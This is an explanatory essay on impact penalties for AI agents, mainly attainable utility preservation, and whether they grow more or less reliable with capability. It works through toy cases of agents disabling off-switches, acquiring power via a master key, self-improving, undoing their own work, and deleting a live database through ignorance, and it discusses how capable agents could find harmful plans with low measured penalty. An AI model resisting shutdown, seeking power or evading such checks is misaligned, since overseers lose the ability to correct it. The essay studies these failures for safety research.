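# Do impact penalties work better or worse as AI agents become more capable?

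## What is an impact penalty, and what would make it robust to changes in capability?

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers an action's score in proportion to how much the action changes the world, or changes what the agent can do, by some stated measure. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a designer writes a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action) and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. Reward functions leave out nearly everything people care about, so designers add an impact penalty to protect what they left out without having to list it all.

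Alex Turner, who proposed the best-known impact penalty in 2018, expected it to become more reliable as agents became more capable. Others have since found ways a capable agent could keep the penalty low and still gain power. Both claims depend on what the penalty measures and which of the agent's abilities is growing.

### Side effects

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands on the shortest route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this case to explain that the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes slightly longer and the reward does not depend on the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not mention.

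A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and people in the way. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every such disruption in advance. Classical AI met the same difficulty in the frame problem, where describing an action requires predicting both what it will change and everything it will leave alone. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that a reward function likewise has to specify both what the agent should change and what it should leave alone, and designers make mistakes far more often on the second part because it covers the whole world outside the task.

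A general penalty might work because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot came to paint or to clean. Side effects are also bad on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to make them worse than better. A penalty on change itself can therefore stand in for an endless list of side effects to avoid, though only coarsely. For example, Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will pick whichever reaction makes the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative releases only oxygen.

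Their definition covers only the side effects that would remain if an oracle gave the agent the best possible behaviour for its reward function. The robot breaks the vase because the best route under its reward goes through it, not because the robot is clumsy, so a more skilful robot with the same reward will find that route more dependably. The problem also applies to agents more recent than the box-pushing robots. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will use fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions never mention the animals.

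### The parts: baseline, deviation and weight

Most proposals share one structure:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the course of events that the designer measures impact against, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far what the agent brought about differs from the baseline. The penalty weight λ sets how much that difference counts relative to performance on the task.

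Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, preferred a subtraction like this to a ban on irreversible changes, because some tasks require them. An agent can get past a vase without breaking it, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out the omelette however large its reward. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by breaking the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

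Choosing a baseline is harder than it looks. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change, including changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In a small test world built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

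The inaction baseline avoids that by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. But it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

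*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing from its current state, so it is penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But this baseline can also remove the incentive to prevent harm the agent has set in motion. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the agent shuts the door. The agent was already penalized for the vase when it opened the door, and shutting the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no known baseline allows desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind.

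All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. Amodei and colleagues earlier gave the milder example of a robot that stops moving while holding a heavy box. Language-model developers avoid this problem with a relative of the impact penalty, which keeps the model's behaviour close to that of its pretrained version. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this method among the ways to constrain capability. Its baseline is the pretrained model's behaviour rather than a state of the world. That baseline is always available, but a small departure from it can still have a large effect.

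A deviation measure based on plain distance between two states depends heavily on how the designer describes a state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as either a constant feature of the room or a constantly changing one. Measuring how hard it would be to return to the baseline works better until the agent does something irreversible. The measure then stays at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

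Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making other states harder to reach, without requiring the designer to specify which states are good. For every possible state of the environment, it compares how quickly the agent could get there from the actual state and from the baseline state, then averages the losses over all states and ignores the gains. If a box blocks the way, pushing it into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it sideways rules out fewer states, so the corner push gets a larger penalty.

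The weight λ sets the trade-off between caution and usefulness. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows this trade-off in an experiment where language-model agents do favours for one another that sometimes harm an absent team. A penalty on those harms cut the rate of harm, among favours set up as traps, from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Penalising these harms was easier than penalising impact in general, because the experimenters had named the harm beforehand.

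### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures changes in what the agent could achieve, not changes to the objects in the room. Attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as it can from its current situation. For example, a person's attainable utility for money is the amount they could still earn in the coming year by trying their hardest, not the amount in their bank account.

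The penalty needs this quantity for single actions, and reinforcement learning already has a name for it. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then plays as well as possible for the rest of the time, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. Each goal has its own Q-values. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which nobody asks the agent to pursue and which serve only as measuring instruments. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent then receives

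R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, Qᵢ belongs to the i-th of them, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. In words: for each auxiliary goal, work out how well the agent could do after acting and after waiting, take the size of the difference, average over the goals, multiply by λ, and subtract. Doing nothing always costs zero.

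*Conservative Agency* argues that a penalty based on goals nobody cares about can still protect what people value, because the abilities to achieve different goals depend on the same things. Wrecking a machine on a factory floor lowers the agent's attainable utility for every goal that needs the machine, probably including the goal the designers should have written down, even if that goal isn't in the auxiliary set. If the penalty deters the agent from wrecking the machine, the designers can notice their mistake, correct the reward and still have a working factory. The argument also assumes that the agent's ability to achieve its goals is a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs, since the formula contains no term for anyone else's abilities. Turner made this assumption explicit in 2018.

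Because it uses the absolute value, AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as much as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. The two are otherwise closely related. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for being in that state, then under certain conditions it becomes relative reachability with gains also penalized. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the example of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility on almost every goal, since a switched-off agent achieves none of them. AUP would penalize that gain heavily, while a penalty on losses alone would ignore it.

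The size of the penalty depends on how the agent makes the comparison. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, the goal is worth 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If it waits one step, it can still serve that goal best by disabling the switch at the next opportunity, which is worth γ/(1−γ). The difference is 1. If the agent had instead compared staying on with actually shutting down, the difference would have been 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at the paper's usual discount factor of 0.996. To get the larger number, the agent must simulate several steps of doing nothing in a row, which requires a model of how the world works. The formula therefore gives the right answer here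 only if the agent is capable of that simulation.

### The paint bucket

In Turner's smallest worked example, from 2018, an agent stands in a square. A bucket of paint is in the square to its right, and a closet with a one-way door is below it. The agent can knock over the bucket, enter the closet or do nothing. Its task is to get the square painted. The four auxiliary goals are for the square to be painted, the square to be unpainted, the agent to be in the closet and the agent to be outside the closet. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't.

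At the start, all four goals are attainable. Spilling the paint makes "unpainted" permanently unattainable, so the agent loses one of the four goals. Entering the closet loses two, because the agent can no longer get out or reach the bucket. Turner then divides the penalty by an impact unit, which is the penalty for some tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. In this example, the unit is 0.5.

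| Action | Auxiliary goals lost | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 0.5 | Task value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spill the paint | unpainted | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter the closet | painted; outside the closet | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent spills the paint and then stops. The spill is irreversible, but the task requires it, as in the omelette example. Dividing by 0.5 has the same effect as setting λ to 2 in the formula above. With λ above 4, the spill would score below zero and the agent would never move.

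The penalty also depends on what the agent believes, even when the formula and the closet stay the same. If the agent doesn't know that the closet door is one-way, it expects that it could walk in, walk out and still do everything it could do before. Its penalty for entering is therefore zero, the same as for standing still.

### Three kinds of robustness

In *Robustness to Scale* (February 2018), Scott Garrabrant provided terms for this worry. He wanted proposals for safe AI to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capability changes, and he distinguished three ways it might change.

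A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the agent being weak. Garrabrant's check is to ask what would happen if the agent really maximised its objective, which for an impact penalty is task reward minus measured penalty. The highest-scoring plan might be modest, or it might be a drastic one with a low measured penalty. A stronger agent considers more plans, so it has more chances to find a drastic plan of this kind. Garrabrant gives a closely similar example, in which a designer adds restrictions so that the best way to earn the reward is also harmless, and a stronger system gets round them.

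Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite failure. In a chaotic world, an agent with a very good physics engine can foresee that any movement will eventually alter the weather. If the penalty counts that as impact, it penalizes every action heavily and the agent stops acting. They advise against making the agent's predictions worse, since it needs them to avoid real harm, and say that the penalty needs to be as sophisticated as the agent.

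Scaling down covers the case where an agent is weaker than its designer assumed. Garrabrant concedes that a design can't really keep working then, and asks only that it fail gracefully. His example is a system that acts on predictions of what people would approve of. The predictions go wrong, the errors compound, and the system ends up pursuing something close to random. AUP also depends on predictions, because its formula calls for the Q-values of perfect play and the agent has only its own estimates. For AUP, graceful failure would mean errors that push the agent towards inaction, in settings where inaction is safe. Random noise can do this. The noise in the two Q-values rarely cancels, and because the formula takes absolute values, it raises the average penalty on harmless actions. Ignorance has the opposite effect. An agent that doesn't know about the one-way door gives both options the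 same value, so it incurs no penalty for an action that should be penalized.

Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in capability between the parts of one system. Garrabrant's example is a system in which one component suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them. If the first becomes more capable than the second, it may start producing plans that exploit flaws the second can't detect. A commenter on his post, adamShimi, doubted that this was as fundamental as the other two kinds of robustness, because developers tend to train the parts by the same method and there is no general reason for them to differ much in power. There is a reason in AUP, at least as people have run it, because the agent keeps training after the network that estimates the auxiliary Q-values has stopped. In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues trained that network for a million steps, froze it,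 and then trained the agent against it for another 3.9 million.

In these terms, Turner's 2018 prediction was that AUP would be weak on scaling down and strong on scaling up. Garrabrant thought robustness to scale was so hard to achieve that people might have to rely on designs without much of it and take care not to push them too far. That policy is usable only if people can tell how far is too far, and "more capable" is too vague to define that limit.

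### What "more capable" can mean

An agent can become more capable in at least four ways. One is by improving its world model, so that it predicts the effects of actions more accurately. Both Q-values in the formula depend on the world model, and an inaccurate world model was the only shortcoming of the agent that misjudged the closet door.

Another is its planning horizon, how many steps ahead it looks when it estimates what it could achieve. An agent with a short horizon doesn't foresee the vase breaking later. A short horizon also makes the penalty too large for trivial actions. Turner and colleagues found that when the discount factor is low, so that only the near future counts, an agent gets a large penalty just for moving about, because the auxiliary values then depend on what is nearby.

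Search is the skill of finding a good plan, given a model and a horizon. Better search can make the penalty more accurate but also easier to evade. Each Q-value assumes the agent will act optimally from then on, so an agent that searches badly will misjudge its own abilities and get the penalty wrong. But the agent also uses search to choose its actions, so better search makes it better at finding harmful plans that incur a low penalty.

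The last is reach, which is what the agent's actions, tools and permissions let it affect, whether or not it understands the effects. Amodei and colleagues give a useful example in their criticism of empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent controls its future. By that measure, an agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has only one bit of influence, and pressing the button takes no intelligence. Model, horizon and search affect how likely the agent is to get the penalty wrong, and reach affects how much damage follows when it does.

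These four abilities don't have to improve together. A chess program searches better than any human player but can't affect anything beyond the board. A language-model agent with the password to a company's live database has wide reach but may have a poor idea of what depends on which table. So "sub-human" and "human-level" are rough labels, and a forecast that a penalty becomes reliable somewhere below human level doesn't specify which ability has to reach that level first. The order could matter a good deal, because an agent whose search and reach are more advanced than its world model would be good at finding plans with a low estimated penalty, bad at estimating that penalty, and in a position to do harm.

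## Why might a penalty work worse in a less capable agent?

Turner made his prediction in September 2018, in the LessWrong post that introduced AUP, which he published as TurnTrout. Under the heading "Robustness to Scale", he wrote that he expected AUP to be less robust and harder to make work in less intelligent agents, and then to become easier and fully robust "sometime before human level". He expected the early difficulty because weak agents "likely won't model the deep connections between their abilities to achieve different goals", but he gave no proof. The same reasoning applies to the closet in his paint example. The agent calculates the penalty from its own estimates, so an effect it doesn't foresee adds nothing to the penalty.

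Those estimates are also very hard to make under the 2018 definition. In its full form, the set of auxiliary goals contains every goal that a computer program could express, with more weight on simpler ones. The agent has to estimate how well it could achieve each goal over a horizon at least as long as the period in which it operates, which Turner said could be 100 years, for example. No real agent could do that calculation exactly, and a weak agent's estimates will be much less accurate than a more capable one's.

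### A master key

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with four locked rooms. It has four auxiliary goals, one for getting into each room, scored 1 or 0 as in the paint example. Its task is to enter room 1, which is worth 1, and λ is 2. A key lies on a table that a caretaker is about to clear. If the agent doesn't take the key now, every room will stay shut.

A weak agent believes that the key opens only room 1. It expects taking the key to change one of four auxiliary goals, so the penalty is 1/4, taking the key is worth 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the agent takes it. A better-informed agent knows that this is a master key. Taking it would change all four goals, so the penalty is 1, taking the key is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent leaves it.

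The penalty can stop an agent that only suspects the key is a master key. If the agent gives this probability p, its expected penalty is (1 + 3p)/4 and taking the key is worth (1 − 3p)/2, which is negative once p passes 1/3. A moderately capable agent whose suspicion passes that threshold will leave the key alone. This favours Turner's guess that the problem ends somewhere below human level, at least for effects that an agent has some reason to suspect. An agent that has never considered the possibility has p = 0, so it will still take the key.

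A heavier penalty weight can't make up for the missing knowledge. The weak agent can't tell the two kinds of key apart, so it values each at 1 − λ/4. It takes both kinds when λ is below 4 and refuses both when λ is above 4. The informed agent values an ordinary key at 1 − λ/4 and a master key at 1 − λ, so any λ between 1 and 4 makes it take ordinary keys and leave master keys.

### How far ahead the agent looks

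Even an agent that knows what the key opens must look more than a step or two ahead for the penalty to work. Suppose each auxiliary goal now gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends inside that goal's room. The agent can be inside any room in 2 steps with the key, but without it has to fetch the caretaker, which takes 6. The penalty for each goal is the difference between the total rewards with and without the key, divided by the horizon so that long and short horizons are comparable. The last column gives the penalty for a building with no caretaker, where an agent without the key never gets in.

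| Horizon | Steps inside with key | Steps inside without key | Difference ÷ horizon | If there is no other way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98 | 94 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

An agent with a horizon of 2 sees no difference in either building. A longer horizon raises the penalty for a permanent change in ability and, after a point, lowers the penalty for a head start. The lower penalty is often sensible, since arriving 4 steps sooner hardly matters over 100 steps. But a head start could matter a lot if one of the rooms holds the agent's off-switch and somebody else is on the way there.

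The fall comes from the division, since the undivided difference is 4 at every horizon from 6 upwards. Designers still need to divide by something because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Turner and colleagues divide by the total the agent could achieve after waiting, which gives 1 at a horizon of 10 and, again, about 0.04 at a horizon of 100.

A far-sighted agent can also become short-sighted as a deadline approaches. In the 2018 version of AUP, the agent plans up to a fixed end date, which Turner listed as one of the method's flaws. As that date approaches, the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact, and Turner wondered how much agents would delay actions with lasting effects until near the end.

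### What a longer horizon does not cure

An agent can look a hundred steps ahead and still miss an effect that its description of the world leaves out. If it records the object on the table as "key" but not which locks the key fits, it can't tell a master key from an ordinary one.

Designers sometimes want an agent to describe the world coarsely. Lindner and colleagues discuss earlier advice against very fine detail, with the example of a program that forecasts demand for an online shop better from totals than by modeling each customer. In an impact penalty, coarse features keep the positions of air molecules from counting as impact. But a participant in a 2019 forum discussion of impact measures pointed out that a poisonous gas is also hard to perceive, and people would certainly want the penalty to cover that. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent might benefit from changing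 its own features to predict better, and the designer would then have no control over how fine they are. Such an agent might start noticing both the gas and the air molecules.

An agent can also fail to notice its impact because its causal model is wrong. It sees the right objects but is mistaken about what they do, as with the one-way closet door. Turner assumed that less intelligent agents would have worse models, and some mathematical results now support this. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Its method recovers that model from the agent's behaviour, with less error when the agent performs better or manages more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026)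 extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomized agent is less accurate.

These theorems guarantee a minimum accuracy for the agent's model, and that minimum is lower for less capable agents. They don't show that every weak agent has a bad model, since an agent could understand its surroundings well and still plan badly. The guarantee also depends on how varied the goals are. An agent that has only worked in room 1 can be excellent at its job without knowing anything about rooms 2 to 4. Even if an agent's behaviour encodes an accurate model, its estimates for the auxiliary goals may not come from that model.

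A learning agent gets those estimates from experience and can learn them badly. Turner and colleagues prove that the AUP penalty converges to its correct value if the agent learns in a finite environment and never stops exploring. It follows from their proof that if every auxiliary estimate is within δ of the truth, the average penalty is within 2δ of the truth. The weak agent's estimates in the corridor are off by 1 for three rooms out of four, so its penalty is too low by 3/4.

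The proof describes an agent that has finished learning, and a weak agent hasn't. To find out by trial and error that a key opens four doors, an agent has to take the key and try the doors. That is harmless in a simulator, but in a real building the agent would have to cause the side effect to learn the penalty for it. Turner did see an advantage over ordinary training, which is that an AUP agent becomes much less likely to take an action as soon as it realizes the consequences are big, without waiting for a person to tell it they are bad. But this doesn't prevent the first side effect if the agent learns only from what has already happened.

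Making an agent look further ahead can also make its penalty less accurate. In one of the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used, AUP did less well as the discount factor approached 1, because auxiliary values that depend on the distant future take more experience to learn.

### Protecting a weak agent

One of Turner's two proposals for weak agents in 2018 was to choose the auxiliary goals by hand. He thought that a very capable agent could use a random set, because power helps with nearly any goal, but that near-term agents would need goals related to the things they should be careful with. For a robot crossing a factory floor, he suggested goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets, and conjectured that the robot would then move around fairly carefully.

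Turner and colleagues later described how an agent might get good estimates for such goals. The designers first train it to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. They then give it a more ambitious job, using what it learned about the first three tasks as its auxiliary values. A weak agent could learn connections through this practice that it wouldn't work out for itself.

The drawback is that the designer is again deciding what matters. A commenter on the 2018 post, who had a far more powerful agent in mind, objected that the method depends crucially on having a good set of goals. Choosing goals is still less work than listing side effects, since the single goal of making widgets covers everything the agent knows will affect widget-making. But if the robot doesn't know that the cable it is about to cut powers the widget machine, the widget goal adds nothing to the penalty for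 cutting it.

Turner's other answer was that an agent's ignorance limits the damage it can do. He leaned towards "not likely" on whether inaccurate models would allow high impact in practice. He thought an agent with a terrible model probably couldn't have a large impact, provided that designers don't start it off near the means to have one.

This argument is fairly convincing for gains in power. The weak agent in the corridor has a master key but will use it only on room 1, because it doesn't know the key has other uses. But an agent can destroy something without that kind of understanding. Suppose a company gives an agent the password to its live database and asks it to free up storage. The agent mistakes the customer table for an old backup. Its four auxiliary goals are to answer a support ticket, issue an invoice, ship an order and produce a sales report, and all of them need that table.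 If nobody can restore the data, the correct penalty for deleting it is 1, the highest possible. The agent estimates the penalty as 0, so it deletes the table.

Turner's proviso excludes this agent, because the password is itself a means of great impact. His argument that people are safe from a weak agent therefore depends mostly on the proviso. It applies to an agent whose permissions are as narrow as its understanding, and someone other than the agent has to keep them narrow.

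Weak agents also learn while operating, and it matters whether they learn before or after they act. In one of Turner's examples, which turns out well, an agent sits in its favourite square and believes that a person is only 0.1% likely to switch it off. It then sees the person getting the off-switch ready and expects to be off very soon. Because the baseline changes with the agent's beliefs, doing nothing now means being off. Disabling the switch would therefore bring a penalty of 1.9 in Turner's units, while the task is worth at most 1. The agent stays where it is and lets the person switch it off.

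In the corridor, the same moving baseline works against the designers by discouraging the agent from giving up power it has gained. Suppose the weak agent takes the key, incurring a quarter of the proper penalty, and discovers a day later that it opens every room. Doing nothing now means holding a master key, so the agent incurs no penalty for keeping it. Giving it back for good would make all four rooms unattainable, and with λ at 2 the agent would lose 2 points.

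### Why a failure in weak agents matters

In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (2019), Turner asked other LessWrong readers for reasons to doubt that work on impact measures would help much with AI alignment, and offered a list he had written in five minutes. One entry was that a clean impact measure may be possible, "but only for powerful agents". The next was that a measure may miss impactful actions "if you can't predict at near human level".

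Turner raised these points himself, and he explained that the list mixed points he agreed with and points he thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. They therefore don't independently support his 2018 prediction, and they make it look somewhat less plausible. In 2018 he expected full robustness before human level, but in the 2019 entry he allows that an agent may have to be close to human level before the penalty stops missing things. His remark about powerful agents is also part of a worry that, without a clean measure, it may be much harder to get low-impact agents to do anything worthwhile.

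A failure that affects only weak agents can matter even if developers will later replace them with better ones. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a reason to take such failures seriously. Its author came to this view after noticing how often researchers argue that alignment would be solved if some other thing were done perfectly. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Researchers who could see everything a system thinks could catch every problem before it did any harm, but that argument fails if their tools, however good, show them only most of it.

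The argument for AUP has the same form. AUP limits side effects if the agent knows how each action changes what it can achieve. In the corridor, three wrong estimates were enough to turn a refusal into an acceptance. Nothing about the result would have alerted the designers, because a low penalty looks the same whether the agent is ignorant or the action is harmless. AUP therefore falls short of the graceful failure that Garrabrant asked for.

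One commenter on Garrabrant's post saw no strong reason to worry about scaling down if developers can verify by experiment that the relevant component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. For AUP, that component is the agent's estimates, and some of them are easy to test. Developers can put a master key in front of the agent and see whether it computes a penalty of 1/4 or 1. But they can do this only for effects they already know about, and a general penalty is meant to cover the ones they haven't thought of.

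## Why might a penalty become reliable once an agent is capable enough?

Turner hoped that the designers of a capable agent wouldn't have to anticipate every side effect, because the most dangerous ones all leave the agent with more power. His 2018 argument has five steps.

1. The same few means help with nearly every goal. They include staying switched on, having resources and being free to act.
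2. A capable agent knows this, so its estimates of what it could achieve take it into account.
3. A plan that gains the agent any of these means will therefore change its attainable utility on almost every auxiliary goal, whatever those goals are about.
4. So designers can pick auxiliary goals almost at random and the penalty will still register the gain.
5. If the penalty weight is high enough, the penalty outweighs anything the extra power would add to the task, and the agent leaves the power alone.

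The weak agent with the master key fails at step 2. For a capable agent, most of the doubt is about steps 3 and 4, which need goals to be tightly linked.

### Power as a currency

Turner suspected that AUP works for advanced agents because there is "a common utility achievement currency of power", and that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters. Money is similar. You could check whether someone has become richer by asking how much bread they can now buy, or how many bricks or concert tickets. Almost any goods would work for this check, because money buys all of them.

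Most of the computable goals in the full version of AUP would mean nothing to a person. Turner sorted them into three groups. Some have a score that never changes, so they add almost nothing to the penalty. Others have a score that jumps between 0 and 1 after one arbitrary sequence of events. The agent can score better on the rest by putting in more effort, and Turner expected its estimates of how well it could score on them to rise and fall with its resources.

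The number of random goals that designers need depends on what share of goals a gain in power affects. If it affects 90% of goals, it will go undetected with three random goals only one time in a thousand. If it affects 10%, it will go undetected with ten random goals about 35% of the time.

Turner also considered using a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 as long as the agent is switched on, and thought this would measure power directly. It should measure survival well but resources badly, because an agent that is already 99% sure of staying on can raise its score by at most 0.01, even if it acquires a fortune. Turner set out these ideas in the post *Towards a new impact measure*. The discussion under the post also includes a proposal to penalize the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, which became a separate version of AUP in 2020.

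### The off-switch

Turner's best example of the argument is about survival. An agent stands in the left-hand square of a row of three and believes there is a 95% chance that a person nearby will try to switch it off. The agent can disable the off switch, shut itself down, move or do nothing. It has three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square, again scored 1 or 0.

If the agent waits and the person switches it off, all three goals are worth 0. If it disables the switch, all three are worth 1. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

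0.95 × (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.95, or 19/20.

Dividing by an impact unit of 0.5, as in the paint example, gives a penalty of 1.9. No task in this version of AUP is worth more than 1, so the agent does better leaving the switch alone, whatever its task. Shutting itself down has a small penalty, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, because the agent would lose its 5% chance of staying on.

The penalty still deters the agent from disabling the off switch even if the agent badly misjudges how likely the person is to use it. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of shutdown is p. The penalty for disabling the switch is then p, or 2p after scaling. Disabling the switch helps with the task only if the person would have used it, so it adds at most p to the task's expected value. The scaled penalty is therefore at least twice the gain, whatever p is.

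The belief that makes disabling the off-switch attractive also raises the penalty for doing so. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent could know why the key was useful without knowing why it should leave it alone. AUP should be most reliable in cases like the off-switch, and the agent needn't be especially clever. It only has to understand that being switched off would stop it from achieving anything and that disabling the switch would prevent the shutdown.

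The example also depends on how Turner defines goals. He scores them by what the agent observes and sets every goal to 0 once the agent is off. A goal such as "somebody paints the square" would score 0 after shutdown, even if a person then painted it. So in this version of AUP, staying on helps with every goal the agent could achieve. The definition doesn't guarantee that money or influence would also help with every goal.

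Outside a toy example, nearly everything an agent does makes people slightly more or less likely to switch it off, and a capable agent will foresee many of these shifts. In the three-square example, a shift of one percentage point incurs a penalty of 0.02. Turner expected such penalties to make agents much less likely to do things people might disapprove of, but he acknowledged that an agent might still do a small harm if it was practically sure nobody would find out.

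Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the 2018 post, worried that this effect might stop agents from doing anything useful. He imagined a case where people are comfortable with the reference action, such as making a paperclip, but any other action makes them a little more likely to switch the agent off. Turner replied that he went back and forth on whether the effect was good. AUP also penalizes making shutdown less likely, so it would penalize an agent for reassuring people by behaving well.

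### Self-improvement

Turner made a similar argument about self-improvement. People usually expect an agent to work on improving itself as soon as it realizes the benefits, and Turner conjectured that AUP would steeply penalize general self-improvement from that same moment. An upgrade is only worth making if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of its planning period. If the agent looks at least that far ahead when it estimates how well it could achieve its auxiliary goals, those estimates will change too.

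Suppose an agent has ten auxiliary goals, one of them closely related to its task, and λ is 2. It expects to score 0.4 on the task and 0.4 on each auxiliary goal. A general upgrade would raise all these scores to 0.6. The penalty is 0.2, so the upgrade is worth 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2. A narrow upgrade would raise only the task and the related goal to 0.6. Its penalty is 0.02, so it is worth 0.2 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.16. The agent makes the narrow upgrade and not the general one, as Turner imagined it would.

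The formula doesn't fully support this, however. Q-values assume perfect planning, so an upgrade that only improves the agent's planning changes none of them, and the penalty is zero. The penalty would register the upgrade only if attainable utility were defined as what the agent could achieve with its actual planning ability. Turner listed the lack of a formal treatment of self-improvement among his method's flaws.

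More memory or faster hardware might still change the Q-values if the agent's model of the world includes what they would let it do. So the conjecture looks plausible for an agent that estimates its own abilities realistically, but wrong for one that follows the 2018 definition exactly.

### Theorem 1

Turner also offered a proof that if an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal (Theorem 1). Every action that improves the agent's prospects on its task therefore incurs some penalty.

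The theorem is true, but one step in Turner's proof is too strong. The proof considers an action that raises the agent's prospects, which the agent must expect to make some high-scoring observation more likely. Turner concluded that every other goal that scores this observation highly also becomes more attainable, but the agent might be able to achieve some of those goals just as well by waiting. A shorter proof halves all the scores in the agent's own goal. The result counts as a different goal, and any action that changes the agent's prospects on the original changes its prospects on the halved version by half as much.

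The shorter proof shows that the theorem guarantees little. The "other goal" can be a copy of the agent's own, so the theorem doesn't establish whether unrelated goals share the same means. It also sets no minimum size for the penalty. The weak agent in the corridor satisfies the theorem because taking the key changes its estimate for room 1, but its penalty is only a quarter of what it should be.

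Shah read the theorem as showing that the penalty biases the agent towards inaction, and doubted that it showed that AUP measures impact. He also pointed out that a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure except being a natural concept. An agent with that penalty would never do anything, because no task is worth more than 1. Turner took the theorem to mean that no clever complete plan can advance the agent's goal without changing anything else.

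Shah also noted that the theorem depends on including every computable goal. In his counterexample, the agent's task is to stand in a particular place, in a world where nobody can mend a broken vase or flowerpot. He uses infinitely many auxiliary goals, each of which weights intact vases and intact flowerpots in a different proportion and gives 0 if all of them are broken. If they are all broken when the agent starts, every auxiliary goal gives 0 whatever the agent does, so no action brings a penalty.

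A more capable agent would get the same result, because power doesn't help with goals that are already impossible, and zero is the correct penalty for them. Turner accepted that the theorem needs every computable goal, but thought that power gave informal reasons to expect it to hold for many smaller sets of goals in the real world. That argument relies on the currency idea, which the theorem doesn't prove.

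### The power-seeking theorems

Stronger support came in 2021, when Turner and several co-authors proved the first of their power-seeking theorems, which are about how many goals benefit from keeping options open. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives their definition of power as

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E takes the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In words, power is how well the agent could do from here, averaged over the goals it might have.

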